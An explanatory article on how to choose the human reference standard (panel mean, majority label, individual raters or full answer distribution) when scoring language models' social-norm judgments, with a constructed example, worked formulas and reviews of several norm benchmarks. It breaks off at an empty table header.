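# Choosing the human reference standard when scoring language models on social norms

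## What is compared when a model's norm judgments are scored

A norm judgment is an answer saying how appropriate, acceptable or desirable a behavior is in a given setting. Psychologists have collected such answers from people since at least the 1970s. Researchers now collect them from language models too and check how closely the two sets agree. One reason is robotics, since a robot that assists nurses, for example, has to be quiet or announce itself at the right times. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) proposes that designers find such rules by asking the community in which the robot will work. It defines a norm as an instruction to perform or avoid an action in a given context, which enough members of a community demand of one another and in fact follow. On that definition, the community is the only source of correct answers,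 and its members do not all answer alike. A researcher who wants to score a model must therefore use people's answers to compute a human reference standard, which the model should match.

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used ratings from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The Americans who rated reading in church gave it 6.43 on average, while GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since retired, gave it 2.73. It is hard to say whether this 3.7-point gap, which looks large on such a scale, would be large for one person's rating, because the average does not show how many people gave low ratings. Someone who pictures a person reading a novel in the pew might well answer 3.

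Other studies ask for a choice instead of a rating. *InterSocialBench* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) asked people what a home robot should do when its battery is low and a task starts in about 25 minutes. Of the 16 valid first choices, 11 were for docking and one was for quiet companionship. Yet 12 of the 17 respondents marked quiet companionship as appropriate, so a model that picks it gives an answer that most people accept but almost nobody prefers.

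### The table of items and raters

Both studies yield the same kind of table. Each row is an item, meaning one behavior in one setting, and each column is a rater, a person who answers items. The raters who answered the same item are its panel. The entry $y_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s answer to item $i$. The model adds one more column, where $m_i$ is its answer to item $i$.

Most cells in the human part are usually empty. The church ratings come from *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* (2023), a survey that crossed 37 behaviors with 15 situations to make 555 items. To limit fatigue, the researchers gave each participant ten behaviors in five situations, drawn at random. That is 50 items, or 9 percent of a full column. Because the draw is random, two participants share only four or five items on average, and every panel is a different mix of people.

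The model's column has a rating for every item, but the same question can produce different answers because language models choose their words partly at random. Strimling and colleagues put each item to a model five times and averaged the results. Xu and colleagues put each scenario to seven models under 16 personality descriptions. A model's answers under 16 descriptions are not equivalent to answers from 16 raters, and Xu and colleagues do not treat them as a random sample of human personalities. People and models may also be asked different questions. In the church example, people gave their own rating, whereas the model was asked to estimate the average American rating. Comparing the two assumes that a person's own rating is also an estimate of the shared norm.

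The columns also determine which people the model is compared with. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms and maps the differences between societies. The 6.43 for reading in church comes from Americans on an online recruitment platform in January 2023.

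### From the table to a score

Computing a score from the table requires three decisions: how to summarize people's answers, how to measure the model's closeness to that summary, and which human result to compare the score with.

Researchers most often reduce a panel's answers to the mean for each item. For yes/no questions, the equivalent is the share of people who say yes, which Malle and colleagues use to gauge how prevalent a norm is. Researchers can also keep only the most popular answer. In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) asked nine or ten people per question which object a speaker wanted from a robot, kept the questions where the object the researchers' norm pointed to won or tied for the most votes, and made that object the correct answer. In the questions they kept, 31 to 65 percent of responses named only that object, depending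 on the group of questions. Other options are to keep the whole response distribution, which is the share of raters who gave each possible answer, or to set one person's answers aside and use those.

A mean doesn't show how much people disagree. Suppose four people rate an item 4, 4, 8 and 8, giving a mean of 6. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, here 4, and the standard deviation is its square root, here 2 scale points. (To estimate a population's variance from a sample, statisticians divide the sum of squared distances by one less than the number of answers.) If four other people all answer 6, their mean is also 6, but their standard deviation is zero. A model that answers 6 matches the mean of both groups, although nobody in the first group gave that answer.

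For closeness, two measures dominate when answers are numbers. Let $t_i$ be whatever the model should match on item $i$, and let there be $N$ items. The mean absolute error is the average size of the miss, ignoring its direction:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - t_i|$$

The correlation $r$ runs from −1 to 1 and captures whether two columns rise and fall together. For each item one takes how far the model's answer lies above or below the model's own average $\bar m$, does the same for $t_i$ and its average $\bar t$, and multiplies the two. The products are positive where both lie on the same side. Their sum, rescaled, is the correlation:

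$$r = \frac{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)(t_i-\bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2\,\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}}$$

A model that rates every item exactly two points too low has a correlation of 1 with the human ratings and a mean absolute error of 2. The error doesn't affect a robot that only has to pick the better of two actions, but it would make a robot with a rule such as "ask first if the rating is below 5" ask too often.

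### Target and benchmark

The last of the three decisions causes the most confusion, because "human level" has two meanings. It can mean the target the model should match, as when someone reports that a model comes close to the average human rating, or the benchmark, which is how well people themselves match that target. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) uses the term in the benchmark sense. It says researchers should give a large, representative sample of adults the same tasks under the same conditions as the AI system and measure how they do. The two meanings are easy to distinguish on a test with known answers, because the target comes from the answer key, but with norm judgments people supply both the target and the benchmark.

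*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), a study from outside the field of norms, clearly shows how much the choice of human benchmark matters. Fifteen experts and an ensemble of language models scored the same 71 civil-service tasks with the same rubric. The ensemble's scores correlated at 0.894 with the mean of the fifteen experts. A single expert's scores correlated with the experts' consensus at 0.664 on average, so the ensemble did much better than a single expert. The researchers then randomly split the experts into a group of eight and a group of seven, 500 times, and used the mean of the seven as the target. The ensemble's correlation with this target was 0.87, slightly below the 0.89 for the group of eight.

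A single comparison can also mix the two senses. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) reports a test of a model that grades images, under the heading of a human ceiling. The model's grades correlated at 0.698 with the mean of four annotators, while each annotator correlated with the mean of the other three at 0.587 to 0.657. The "ceiling" here is a benchmark based on the agreement that individual people reach, so a model can exceed it. The model also had an easier target to match, because a mean of four people contains less chance variation than a mean of three, and this may account for some of its lead.

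A reader who gets only the final number cannot see any of this. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), which is about tests of language understanding, recommends that authors publish the individual human answers and state how they computed human performance from them, such as by averaging individual scores or by majority vote. With the individual answers, readers can recompute the score using a different target or benchmark.

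### Why raters disagree

Whether a model should reproduce the differences between people's judgments depends on what causes them. Some are differences of opinion, as when two people picture the same phone call on a bus and only one of them minds it. Others arise because people interpret the item differently. Strimling and colleagues suspect that their raters took reading in church to mean reading hymns, prayers or scripture, and that the models' low ratings fit private reading instead. The designers of the 2023 survey had dropped candidate behaviors that seemed too ambiguous, but they kept "read". The remaining differences come from carelessness, such as clicking through while tired or answering at random.

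*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) separates two causes of misreading, vague instructions and missing context. If the instructions do not cover city names that stand for governments, one rater will label "Berlin" a place and another an organization. If a text contains a slur that its targets have reclaimed, better instructions will not help unless the rater knows who wrote it. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) makes the same distinction and adds a problem of identity, where the answer comes from the wrong kind of respondent. This problem is directly relevant to online norm studies, because when a participant lets a chatbot fill in the questionnaire, a model's answers are recorded as human.

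The available evidence, little of which concerns norms, suggests that plain error explains only part of the disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two data sets in which people compared or rated chatbot responses. Raters disagreed on over 30 percent of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those cases were pure error. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another persists when researchers ask more people, which *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) takes as a sign that noise cannot be the whole explanation. However, Abercrombie and colleagues found that people gave inconsistent responses about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks, according to Xu and Jurgens's summary in *Beyond Consensus* (2026).

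Asking the same person twice is the natural way to separate opinion from slips, but Harvey and colleagues note that researchers rarely do it. They cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research report such a check. The companion-robot study repeated one scenario per participant, and the first choice was the same in 43 cases and different in 56. Participants chose among about ten actions and may have liked several almost equally, so a changed choice isn't necessarily a slip. Xu and colleagues also caution that one repeated item cannot distinguish inattention from a shifting preference. Nor can repetition reliably separate opinion from misreading, because a person who misreads an item may misread it the same way again. Written reasons help more with detecting misreadings. Abrams and colleagues collected them, and one participant explained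 a choice by saying they had assumed the job was to tidy up library books.

Each source of disagreement calls for different treatment. Random slips mostly cancel out in the mean of a large panel, and no one wants a model to imitate them. The mean conceals a real split of opinion, which is a fact about the community. When raters disagree because they read an item in two different ways, the item is at fault, and the mean combines answers to two different questions. Low disagreement doesn't guarantee sound ratings either, since raters can agree because they all misunderstood the instructions in the same way, as Harvey and colleagues point out.

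### The constructed example

Real data sets differ in so many respects that it is hard to see what a change of reference standard does on its own. An invented data set, the constructed example, keeps everything else fixed. Each item has a true mean $\mu_i$, the average it would get if the whole population answered. A person's answer is that mean plus a personal deviation, and the model's answer is the same mean plus an error of the model's own:

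$$y_{ij} = \mu_i + e_{ij}, \qquad m_i = \mu_i + d_i$$

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Variance of the true means $\mu_i$ across items | 4 (standard deviation 2) |
| Standard deviation of people's deviations $e_{ij}$ | 2 |
| Standard deviation of the model's errors $d_i$ | 1 |
| Raters per item | 40 |
| Items per rater | 50 |

The deviations and errors average zero, are independent of one another and of the true means, and follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions. So about two thirds of people answer within 2 points of an item's true mean, and about two thirds of the model's answers fall within 1 point of it.

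The scatter of 2 is realistic. The standard error of a panel mean, which is the typical distance between the mean of a random panel and the true mean, equals the standard deviation of the answers divided by the square root of the number of raters. Strimling and colleagues report about 40 ratings per item and a median standard error of 0.32. Multiplying 0.32 by the square root of 40 gives a standard deviation of about 2.0. The model's error of 1 is assumed for convenience.

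Real tables are less regular than the constructed example, and the differences matter later. The standard errors in the published ratings run from 0.04 to 0.53, which implies that people nearly all agree on some items, while other items have a scatter above 3. Real raters also differ in strictness. The four annotators in the image study gave average grades between 0.82 and 1.26. A strict rater is strict across items, whereas in the example a person who answers low on one item is no more likely to answer low on the next. The example also ignores the ends of the scale.

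One further item is a yes-or-no question about whether a certain behavior is acceptable. It is separate from the numeric items because averages behave differently when the only answers are yes and no. In the population, 60 percent of people say yes and 40 percent say no, so a panel of 40 would split 24 to 16 on average. The model answers "acceptable" every time.

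## Scoring against the average or majority answer

Most researchers use the panel mean as the target and compute a correlation or mean absolute error across the items. When the answers are choices, they use the most popular answer as the target and measure accuracy, the share of items on which the model gives that answer. Strimling and colleagues used the numeric version to score GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 on the 555 everyday behaviors. The procedure takes little effort, and it can be used even when earlier researchers published only their averages and not the individual answers.

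Averaging over a large panel reduces the influence of both careless answers and sincere minority opinions, but it does not correct a misreading that most raters share. A majority label discards even more information than a mean. The label is the same whether 24 or all 40 of 40 raters answer yes, while the share of yes answers is 0.6 in the first case and 1.0 in the second.

### When correlation and error disagree

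In the constructed example, the model's answers have a correlation of 0.89 with the true means, which is the standard deviation of the true means, 2, divided by that of the model's answers, $\sqrt{4+1}\approx 2.24$. For bell-shaped errors centered on zero, the mean absolute error is about 0.80 times the standard deviation, so it is 0.80 for the model and 1.60 for a typical person. The table also includes two altered predictors.

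| Predictor | Correlation with the true means | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| The model with 2 points added to every answer | 0.89 | 2.02 |
| The overall average rating, given for every item | undefined | 1.60 |
| A typical person | 0.71 | 1.60 |

Adding 2 points to each of the model's answers leaves its correlation at 0.89, still higher than the typical person's, but raises its mean absolute error to about 2.02. Each person in the example rates 50 items, and most people's mean absolute errors over those items fall between about 1.3 and 1.9. Only about one person in a hundred has an error above 2.02.

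The third row shows the opposite failure. A program that gives every item the same rating has learned nothing about norms, yet its error equals a typical person's. The errors are equal here because the example's items differ from one another as much as people differ about an item. More generally, the less the items vary, the easier it is to get a low error without telling them apart. The correlation makes this failure visible, because constant ratings have no correlation with anything.

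Something similar seems to have happened in *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a study of causal and moral judgments. *MoCa* took 206 short stories from 24 cognitive science papers and collected 25 yes/no answers for each. In 144 stories the question was whether someone or something had caused an outcome, and in the other 62 it was whether an act was morally permissible. The study sorted people's answers into yes, no and ambiguous (between 40 and 60 percent said yes), and did the same with the models' probabilities. On the causal stories, GPT-3.5-davinci-v3, an OpenAI model, matched people's class 41.3 percent of the time, against 32.3 percent for Alpaca-7B, a much smaller model. But the mean absolute error, computed on the probabilities, was 0.41 for the OpenAI model and 0.28 for Alpaca, the lowest of the twelve models in the main comparison. Alpaca was close to chance at separating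 the clear yes stories from the clear no stories. Its error was probably low because its probabilities stayed near the middle, and so were never very far from people's answers.

GPT-4 had the highest agreement on these stories, 43.1 percent, and one of the larger errors, 0.44. However, Nie and colleagues advise against comparing chat models with the other models, because they asked chat models for a label instead of calculating a probability.

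### Three robot studies rerun on language models

Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024) applied the procedure to social intuitions about robots in *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?* They reran three earlier studies, with 186, 126 and 239 participants, on five language models. The models date from 2023 or before, so the scores are out of date, but the study still shows what a correlation with average ratings can and cannot establish.

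In one of the three studies, on communication, participants watched 16 videos in which, for instance, a robot knocked a box off a table or drove between two people who were talking. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the robot should apologize, explain its behavior, say what was happening, say what it would do next, ask for help, or carry on without comment. The models read a description of each video and gave the same ratings. The other two studies, by de Graaf and Malle, used one-line stories, such as a robot nurse bringing a big present to a sick boy. People rated how desirable, intentional and surprising each behavior was. One of these studies reported behaviors that people judge the same way for robots and humans, and the other reported behaviors that they judge differently.

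Wachowiak and colleagues compared the two sets of ratings using Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the ratings in each set from lowest to highest and then correlates the ranks. Shifting every rating in a set by the same amount, or stretching or squeezing the scale without changing the order, leaves the correlation unchanged.

GPT-4's rank correlation with people averaged 0.82 in the communication study, ranging from 0.66 for carrying on without comment to 0.94 for asking for help. It averaged 0.83 on the stories that people judge alike for robots and humans. GPT-3.5 reached 0.54 in the communication study and 0.66 on those stories. Memorization is an unlikely explanation, since the communication data were unpublished at the time and reworded versions of the stories still gave 0.81.

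The remaining study tested whether models could match the difference between people's ratings of a robot and of a human doing the same thing. GPT-4 scored 0.64 for intentionality, 0.20 for desirability and 0.03 for surprisingness, because the models tended to give the same rating whether a robot or a human acted. A model can therefore rank behaviors in nearly the right order and still miss the effect of who is acting, which is what a robot designer most needs it to capture.

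GPT-4 also gave higher ratings than people did. For the options of saying what was happening and saying what came next, its ratings were 1.8 points higher on average, on a scale that spans only 4 points. It gave a 4 to many situations that people often rated between 1 and 3. Yet the rank correlations for these two options were 0.89 and 0.78, much like those of the shifted model in the constructed example. For robot behavior that people found ambiguous, GPT-4's desirability ratings were 1.3 points higher than theirs, on a scale from −5 to 5.

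In the communication study, GPT-4 overrated narration more than other options, so even a robot that only picks the option GPT-4 rates highest could narrate when people would rather it apologized or kept quiet. Wachowiak and colleagues computed a separate correlation for each option across situations, so none of the six coefficients can reveal a wrong choice between options.

Nobody calculated how well one participant's ratings correlate with the average of the others, so a reader cannot tell whether 0.82 is better or worse than a person would do. Each coefficient in the communication study is based on 16 situations, so chance also affects the figures considerably. The spread of answers was not scored either. Wachowiak and colleagues point out that a model gives one answer where a group of people gives a distribution, and that taking only the model's most likely answer reinforces the habit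 of looking only at averages. They suggest drawing several answers from the model or using the probability it assigns to each rating.

These correlations are limited evidence of how well a model would perform in a working robot. When GPT-4 received video frames and dialogue instead of written descriptions, its average correlation in the communication study fell to 0.57, and it described only half of the videos correctly.

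### Scoring one rater at a time

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* that in most settings researchers should score a model against each rater's answers separately and then average the scores, rather than combine the answers before scoring. Their opening example is a company that wants a language model to flag comments that break its rules. The model matches the majority of human raters on 80 percent of comments, which looks too low. The company's data scientists object that the raters also disagreed with each other, and that missing a comment 90 percent of raters would flag is worse than missing one 60 percent would flag.

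Whether this advice applies depends on two properties of the task. The first, called objectivity, means that every item has a correct answer regardless of what raters think. Whether a tumor is present has such an answer, but whether a joke is funny depends on who hears it. The second, called equanimity, means that a mistake does the same harm however obvious the item was. A missed tumor is equally bad for the patient whether it was easy or hard to see, but the hospital may face greater legal liability for missing one that 90 percent of radiologists would have caught.

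| Does a correct answer exist? | Is every error equally bad? | What to score against |
|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Each rater separately, then average the scores |
| Yes | No | Each rater separately, then average the scores |
| Yes | Yes, and the correct answers are available | The correct answers |
| Yes | Yes, but the correct answers are unavailable | No procedure has a theoretical justification |

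The argument for the top row starts from the premise that, if people legitimately differ, a model's value on an item is the chance that its answer satisfies a randomly chosen person. On the yes-or-no item of the constructed example, where 60 percent of the population says yes and the model always says "acceptable", that chance is 60 percent. Scoring against one random rater gives 60 percent on average, so the estimate is unbiased. Scoring against a majority vote overestimates the model's value, because a panel of three has a yes majority 64.8 percent of the time, a panel of five 68.3 percent and a panel of 41 about 90 percent. As the panel grows, the measured score approaches 100 percent. With the constructed example's expected split of 24 to 16, the model scores 100 percent against the majority and 60 percent against individuals. Resnick and colleagues use the same 60 percent case in their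 proof.

Extra raters are still useful if each one produces a separate score, because the mean of many scores varies less by chance. Taking a majority vote before scoring causes the error.

Scoring against the majority answer can also rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose a test has ten behaviors, and 90 percent of people accept each of four of them while 40 percent accept each of the other six. One model approves of everything and another disapproves of everything. A random person agrees with the approving model 60 percent of the time (0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 40) and with the disapproving one 40 percent of the time. Against majority labels, the approving model gets four items right and the disapproving model gets six. The ranking reverses because a majority label counts the same whether 60 or 90 percent of people agree with it.

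Numeric ratings are less vulnerable. If $\mu$ is the population's mean for an item and $\sigma^2$ the variance of people's answers, the expected squared distance between a model's answer $m$ and a random person's answer $y$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(m-y)^2\big] = (m-\mu)^2 + \sigma^2$$

The second term is the same for every model, so scoring against individuals raises all squared errors by the same amount and cannot change the ranking. It does change how large the differences look. In the constructed example, the model's mean absolute error rises from 0.80 against the true means to 1.78 against one rater at a time, while a typical person's rises from 1.60 to 2.26. The model's error goes from half the person's to about four fifths of it. Even a predictor that predicted every true mean exactly would have an error of 1.60 against individual raters.

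Resnick and colleagues treat every answer as an anonymous draw from the item's distribution. This simplification matters for norm data because it ignores that some raters are stricter than others across all items. They also require the raters to represent the population that the model will serve, since otherwise the average score is biased however one computes it. To judge the resulting score, they propose comparing it with human panels of increasing size, which yields a figure called rater equivalence.

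### Shared norm or valid opinions

Social norms are hard to place in the table of procedures because disagreement about them can be interpreted in two ways. One view is that a community has a norm about phone calls on the bus and each person's answer reports it more or less accurately, so disagreement is noise. Another is that each answer is a valid opinion about how others should behave, with no underlying fact for it to get wrong.

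People who hold the second view should score against individuals. Many who hold the first should too, because errors about norms are rarely equally bad. A robot that vacuums through a funeral offends nearly everyone, while one that hums in a corridor annoys some people and pleases others. A designer who considers the funeral worse is not treating the errors equally, as equanimity requires. In that case, Resnick and colleagues recommend individual scoring as a practical choice. It gives more weight to items on which people agree, and researchers can compute it directly from the answers they have.

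The remaining case is a designer who believes in a single correct norm, counts all violations as equal and has only raters to ask. Resnick and colleagues prove that no finite panel of raters is certain to give the same score as the truth would. They also find cases where scoring against one rater ranks two models correctly but scoring against a panel of three reverses the order. A calculation shows why people's answers are an unreliable substitute for the truth. Suppose human labels are right on 90 percent of items. A perfect model matches them 90 percent of the time. A model that repeats every human mistake and makes as many of its own on other items also matches them 90 percent of the time, but it is right on only 80 percent of items. Telling the two models apart requires knowing whether a model's errors coincide with people's.

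Resnick and colleagues consider this combination uncommon. Researchers studying norms can also avoid the problem in a way that radiologists can't, by defining the norm as what people think. If "the norm" means the view that most members of a community hold, the majority of a large random panel will almost certainly match it unless the community is split nearly evenly. Similarly, if the question is what the average American would answer, the panel mean estimates that directly.

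The choice of standard therefore depends on what the researcher wants to show. Scoring against the mean or the majority is reasonable for showing that a model can identify the prevailing view, as it does on the 60 percent item. A researcher who wants to show that a robot's behavior will suit the people it meets should score against individuals, 40 percent of whom object in this case. Even so, no fixed answer to this item can score above 60 percent against individuals, and two randomly chosen people would agree only 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

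### Answer keys built from agreement

Many researchers avoid the problem of disagreement by keeping only items on which people agree. This makes the answer key easier to defend, but it also raises the human score that the model has to reach.

Keeping only the items people agree on can move a model from slightly above a typical person's score to clearly below it, even though the model has not changed. In an invented test, half of the items are clear, with 95 percent of people choosing the most popular answer, and half are contested, with 60 percent choosing it. A random person picks the popular answer 77.5 percent of the time, so a model that picks it on 80 percent of items of both kinds scores slightly higher. The researchers then ask two people about each item and keep the item only if both pick the popular answer. About 90 percent of the clear items remain, along with 36 percent of the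 contested ones. On these items, a new person scores 85 percent and the model still scores 80. If five people have to agree, a new person scores 92 percent. If the researchers take the human score from the same people whose agreement selected the items, it is 100 percent.

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is a test of this kind for models that process images, with 1,853 questions about first-person videos of everyday situations. The model chooses the most appropriate of five options and then the best reason for it. In one video, someone's boot is stuck in the mud, and the options include stepping in to help, keeping a polite distance, and going to dry ground to serve as an anchor. A language model wrote most of the options, and human validators marked the best.

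Two validators had to agree on the best action. Rezaei and colleagues report that this requirement halved the number of usable samples and that expert checks then removed 15 percent of the remainder. The validators were Americans who had passed a screening task that two thirds of applicants failed. Rezaei and colleagues wanted a human score that others could replicate, and agreement between two people makes it more likely that an item has a defensible answer. But they also describe conflicts between norms as the most fruitful cases to test, and validators would probably disagree most about those cases.

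| | Full set (1,853 questions) | Verified set (200 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement required | Two people | Five people |
| Human score | 92.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, action and reason both right | 53.9% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, action right | 61.4% | 75.8% |

The best published scores belong to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model that newer models have overtaken, so they are weak evidence about current systems. If the human score of 100 percent on the verified set comes from the five validators whose agreement defined that set, it was guaranteed and shows little about people. The model's score rose more than the human score did between the full set and the verified set, which suggests that some of its "errors" on the full set were answers to questions on which people also disagree.

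The gap between 53.9 and 92.4 percent needs careful reading for a second reason. The human score is 92.4 percent for actions, for reasons and for both together, as one would expect if people chose an action and its reason as a single package, as the validators did. The model chose them separately and had to get both right. Its score for the action alone is probably the fairer comparison. That score is still 31 points below the human one, a much larger gap than the two-person filter produced in the invented test. The filter may therefore account for some of the model's deficit, but not all of it.

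Abrams and colleagues also removed questions on which raters' votes went against the expected answer. They then expanded the set to 9,000 questions, with a thousand for each of nine norms or conflicts between norms. This design makes it easy to compare how models handle each norm. However, accuracy shows only whether a model applies a norm that people have endorsed, not how it answers when people disagree.

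Several newer robot benchmarks test conduct against fixed criteria instead of average ratings. *NoRA* (2026), which tests reasoning about first-person video, describes EgoNormia as its closest predecessor and multiple choice as too blunt a format to diagnose how a model reasons. In *NormAct* (2026), a model plans a robot's actions, and a program checks whether the plan reaches the goal and respects an unstated norm. For four types of task, the norm concerns what the robot says, and GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, judges compliance. Without hints, all three models tested reached the goal more often than they complied with the norm. The validity of scores based on fixed criteria depends on whether the designers chose criteria that the community would accept.

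*NormGym* (2026) reports a human score alongside such criteria. A planner that ignores norms completes every task but scores zero on the main measure, joint success. People scored 88 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 55.3 and 51.3 percent in two sets of results, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44.0 and 40.7 percent. Claude Opus 5 finished the task at least 95 percent of the time, so task completion was seldom the obstacle. On norms about allocation, however, people scored only 67 percent, while a language model listed as already knowing the norm scored about 85 percent or more. If the designers had kept only the situations that every person handled correctly, the human score would have been 100 percent here as well.

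## Scoring against the full spread of answers

On the 60 percent item of the constructed example, the majority label is "acceptable", just as it would be if nobody objected. Researchers who want the objections of the other 40 percent to count can use the whole response distribution as the human reference standard. They use a panel to estimate the share of people who give each answer, obtain a distribution of answers from the model, and measure the distance between the two. On this item the model answers "acceptable" every time, which matches the majority label but differs from the human share by 0.40.

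### Measures of distance

Let $p_k$ be the share of people who give answer $k$, and $q_k$ the model's share. The simplest measure is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

It equals the smallest share of answers that would have to change to make the two distributions identical, so it runs from 0 to 1. With two possible answers, it is the difference between the two shares of "yes", which is where the 0.40 comes from.

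Total variation ignores the order of a rating scale. Suppose half of a panel rates a behavior 4 out of 5 and the other half rates it 5. Model A answers 3 half the time and 4 otherwise, while model B answers 1 half the time and 4 otherwise. Both have a total variation of 0.5 from the panel, although model B gives the behavior the worst possible rating half the time.

The Wasserstein distance tells them apart. It is the average number of scale points by which answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. On a scale with steps of one point, researchers can compute it from cumulative shares, where $P_k$ is the share of people who answer $k$ or lower and $Q_k$ is the model's share:

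$$W = \sum_k |P_k - Q_k|$$

| Rating | People at or below it | Model A at or below it | Model B at or below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Model A differs from people by 0.5 in two rows, so its distance is 1 point. Model B differs by 0.5 in four rows, so its distance is 2 points. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) therefore uses the Wasserstein distance for survey questions with ordered answers. It uses total variation for questions from a game show, where answers such as "magazines" and "newspapers" have no order.

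Cross-entropy depends on the probability that the model gave to the answers people chose:

$$\text{CE} = -\sum_k p_k \ln q_k$$

Lower cross-entropy is better, and it is lowest when the model's shares equal people's. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. The minimum is above zero unless people are unanimous. Like total variation, cross-entropy ignores the order of the answers, but the two differ in how heavily they penalize confidence, as the 60 percent item shows.

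| Model's share of "acceptable" | Total variation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| 99% | 0.39 | 1.85 |
| 100% | 0.40 | infinite |

Raising the model's share for an answer from 90 to 99 percent adds 0.09 to the total variation but nearly doubles the cross-entropy. A share of zero can make the cross-entropy infinite, so researchers have to replace zeros with a small number, and the score then depends on the number they pick.

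If a model gives one fixed answer per item, comparing it with the distribution of human answers is equivalent to scoring it against each rater and averaging the results. The total variation distance is then the share of people who gave a different answer, and the Wasserstein distance is the model's average distance from the individual ratings, which is 1.78 points in the constructed example. The two approaches differ only when the model's answers also vary.

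### The noise floor

Two groups of people would not match exactly either. Take two panels of $n$ people from the same population, in which a share $p$ says yes. By chance, each panel's share varies around $p$ with a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. The panels are independent, so the difference between their shares has twice that variance. The average size of the difference is again about 0.80 times its standard deviation, which gives

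$$\text{noise floor} \approx 0.80\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the 60 percent item and panels of 40, the square root is 0.11 and the noise floor is about 0.09. The distance between the distribution and the model that always says "acceptable" is more than four times the noise floor.

Averaging over many items doesn't remove the floor, because a distance is positive whichever panel has the higher share, so chance differences don't cancel. Only more raters per item lower it, and halving it takes four times as many. Subtracting the floor from a measured distance would also be a mistake. When the real gap is large, chance shrinks the measured gap about as often as it enlarges it, so a real gap of 0.34 is measured as about 0.34 on average.

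The floor is higher when there are more possible answers. If people in the constructed example round their ratings to whole points, two panels of 40 differ by an average total variation of about 0.25 and an average Wasserstein distance of about 0.55 points. The model's Wasserstein distance is 1.78 points, even though its error against the true means was half a typical person's.

### Obtaining a distribution from a model

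A panel produces a distribution of answers because it has many members, but researchers have to choose how to get one from a model, and the choice can change the result completely. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared three methods: reading the probability the model assigned to each answer option, telling it to write 30 simulated answers in a row, and asking it to state the percentages directly. Many studies instead ask a model the same question repeatedly and count the answers, which estimates the probabilities that the first method reads directly.

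The models had to predict how groups such as Democrats or Republicans answered questions about politics, values and interest in books. The scores are total variation distances, averaged over questions and groups.

| Source of the distribution | Total variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, stated percentages | 0.229 |
| GPT-4, 30 simulated answers | 0.278 |
| GPT-4, answer probabilities | 0.550 |
| Equal shares for every option | 0.363 |
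| Everything on people's most popular answer | 0.712 |
| 30 random draws from people's real distribution | 0.115 |

GPT-4's stated percentages showed a fair amount of knowledge about these groups, but its answer probabilities did much worse than a program that gives every option the same share. Meister and colleagues showed why the probabilities mislead by telling a model how biased a coin was and asking it to simulate a flip. The probabilities it gave to heads and tails were far from the stated bias, while the percentages it wrote down were close to it. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses stated percentages for this reason. GPT-4 is an old model, so the size of the difference may be different for newer models.

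The last row of the table is a noise floor for a model that knows the real shares but is limited to 30 draws. Stated percentages don't have the sampling error that comes from those draws. On the 60 percent item, a model that stated the true 60 percent would still differ from a panel of 40 by about 0.06 on average, because the panel's share varies from one sample of people to another.

### Moral dilemmas from Reddit

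*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) applied the procedure to judgments close to everyday norms. Its Moral Dilemma Dataset comes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask other users whether they behaved badly. The dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgments of "acceptable" or "unacceptable", about 32 per dilemma. The researchers put each dilemma to a model as many times as people had judged it, then took the difference between the model's share of "acceptable" judgments and the human share.

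The average gap was 0.25 for the best GPT models and 0.28 for Claude models. In the separate results for each model, which differ slightly from these figures, OpenAI's o1 had a gap of 0.23. Drawing the answers from a mix of ten models reduced the gap to 0.22. On the dilemmas that divided people most evenly, the gap rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.3 for the mix, because the models often kept giving one verdict, usually "acceptable".

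With 32 judgments on each side, the noise-floor formula gives 0.10 for an evenly split dilemma, less when people mostly agree, and about 0.08 on average over the whole set. The measured gaps are therefore much too large to be chance. They are less impressive when compared with the scores of two trivial predictors, which follow from the makeup of the data set. The dilemmas are divided almost equally among five bands of majority agreement, from 50 to 60 percent up to 90 to 100 percent.

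| Predictor | Average gap, all dilemmas | Average gap, most divided band |
|---|---|---|
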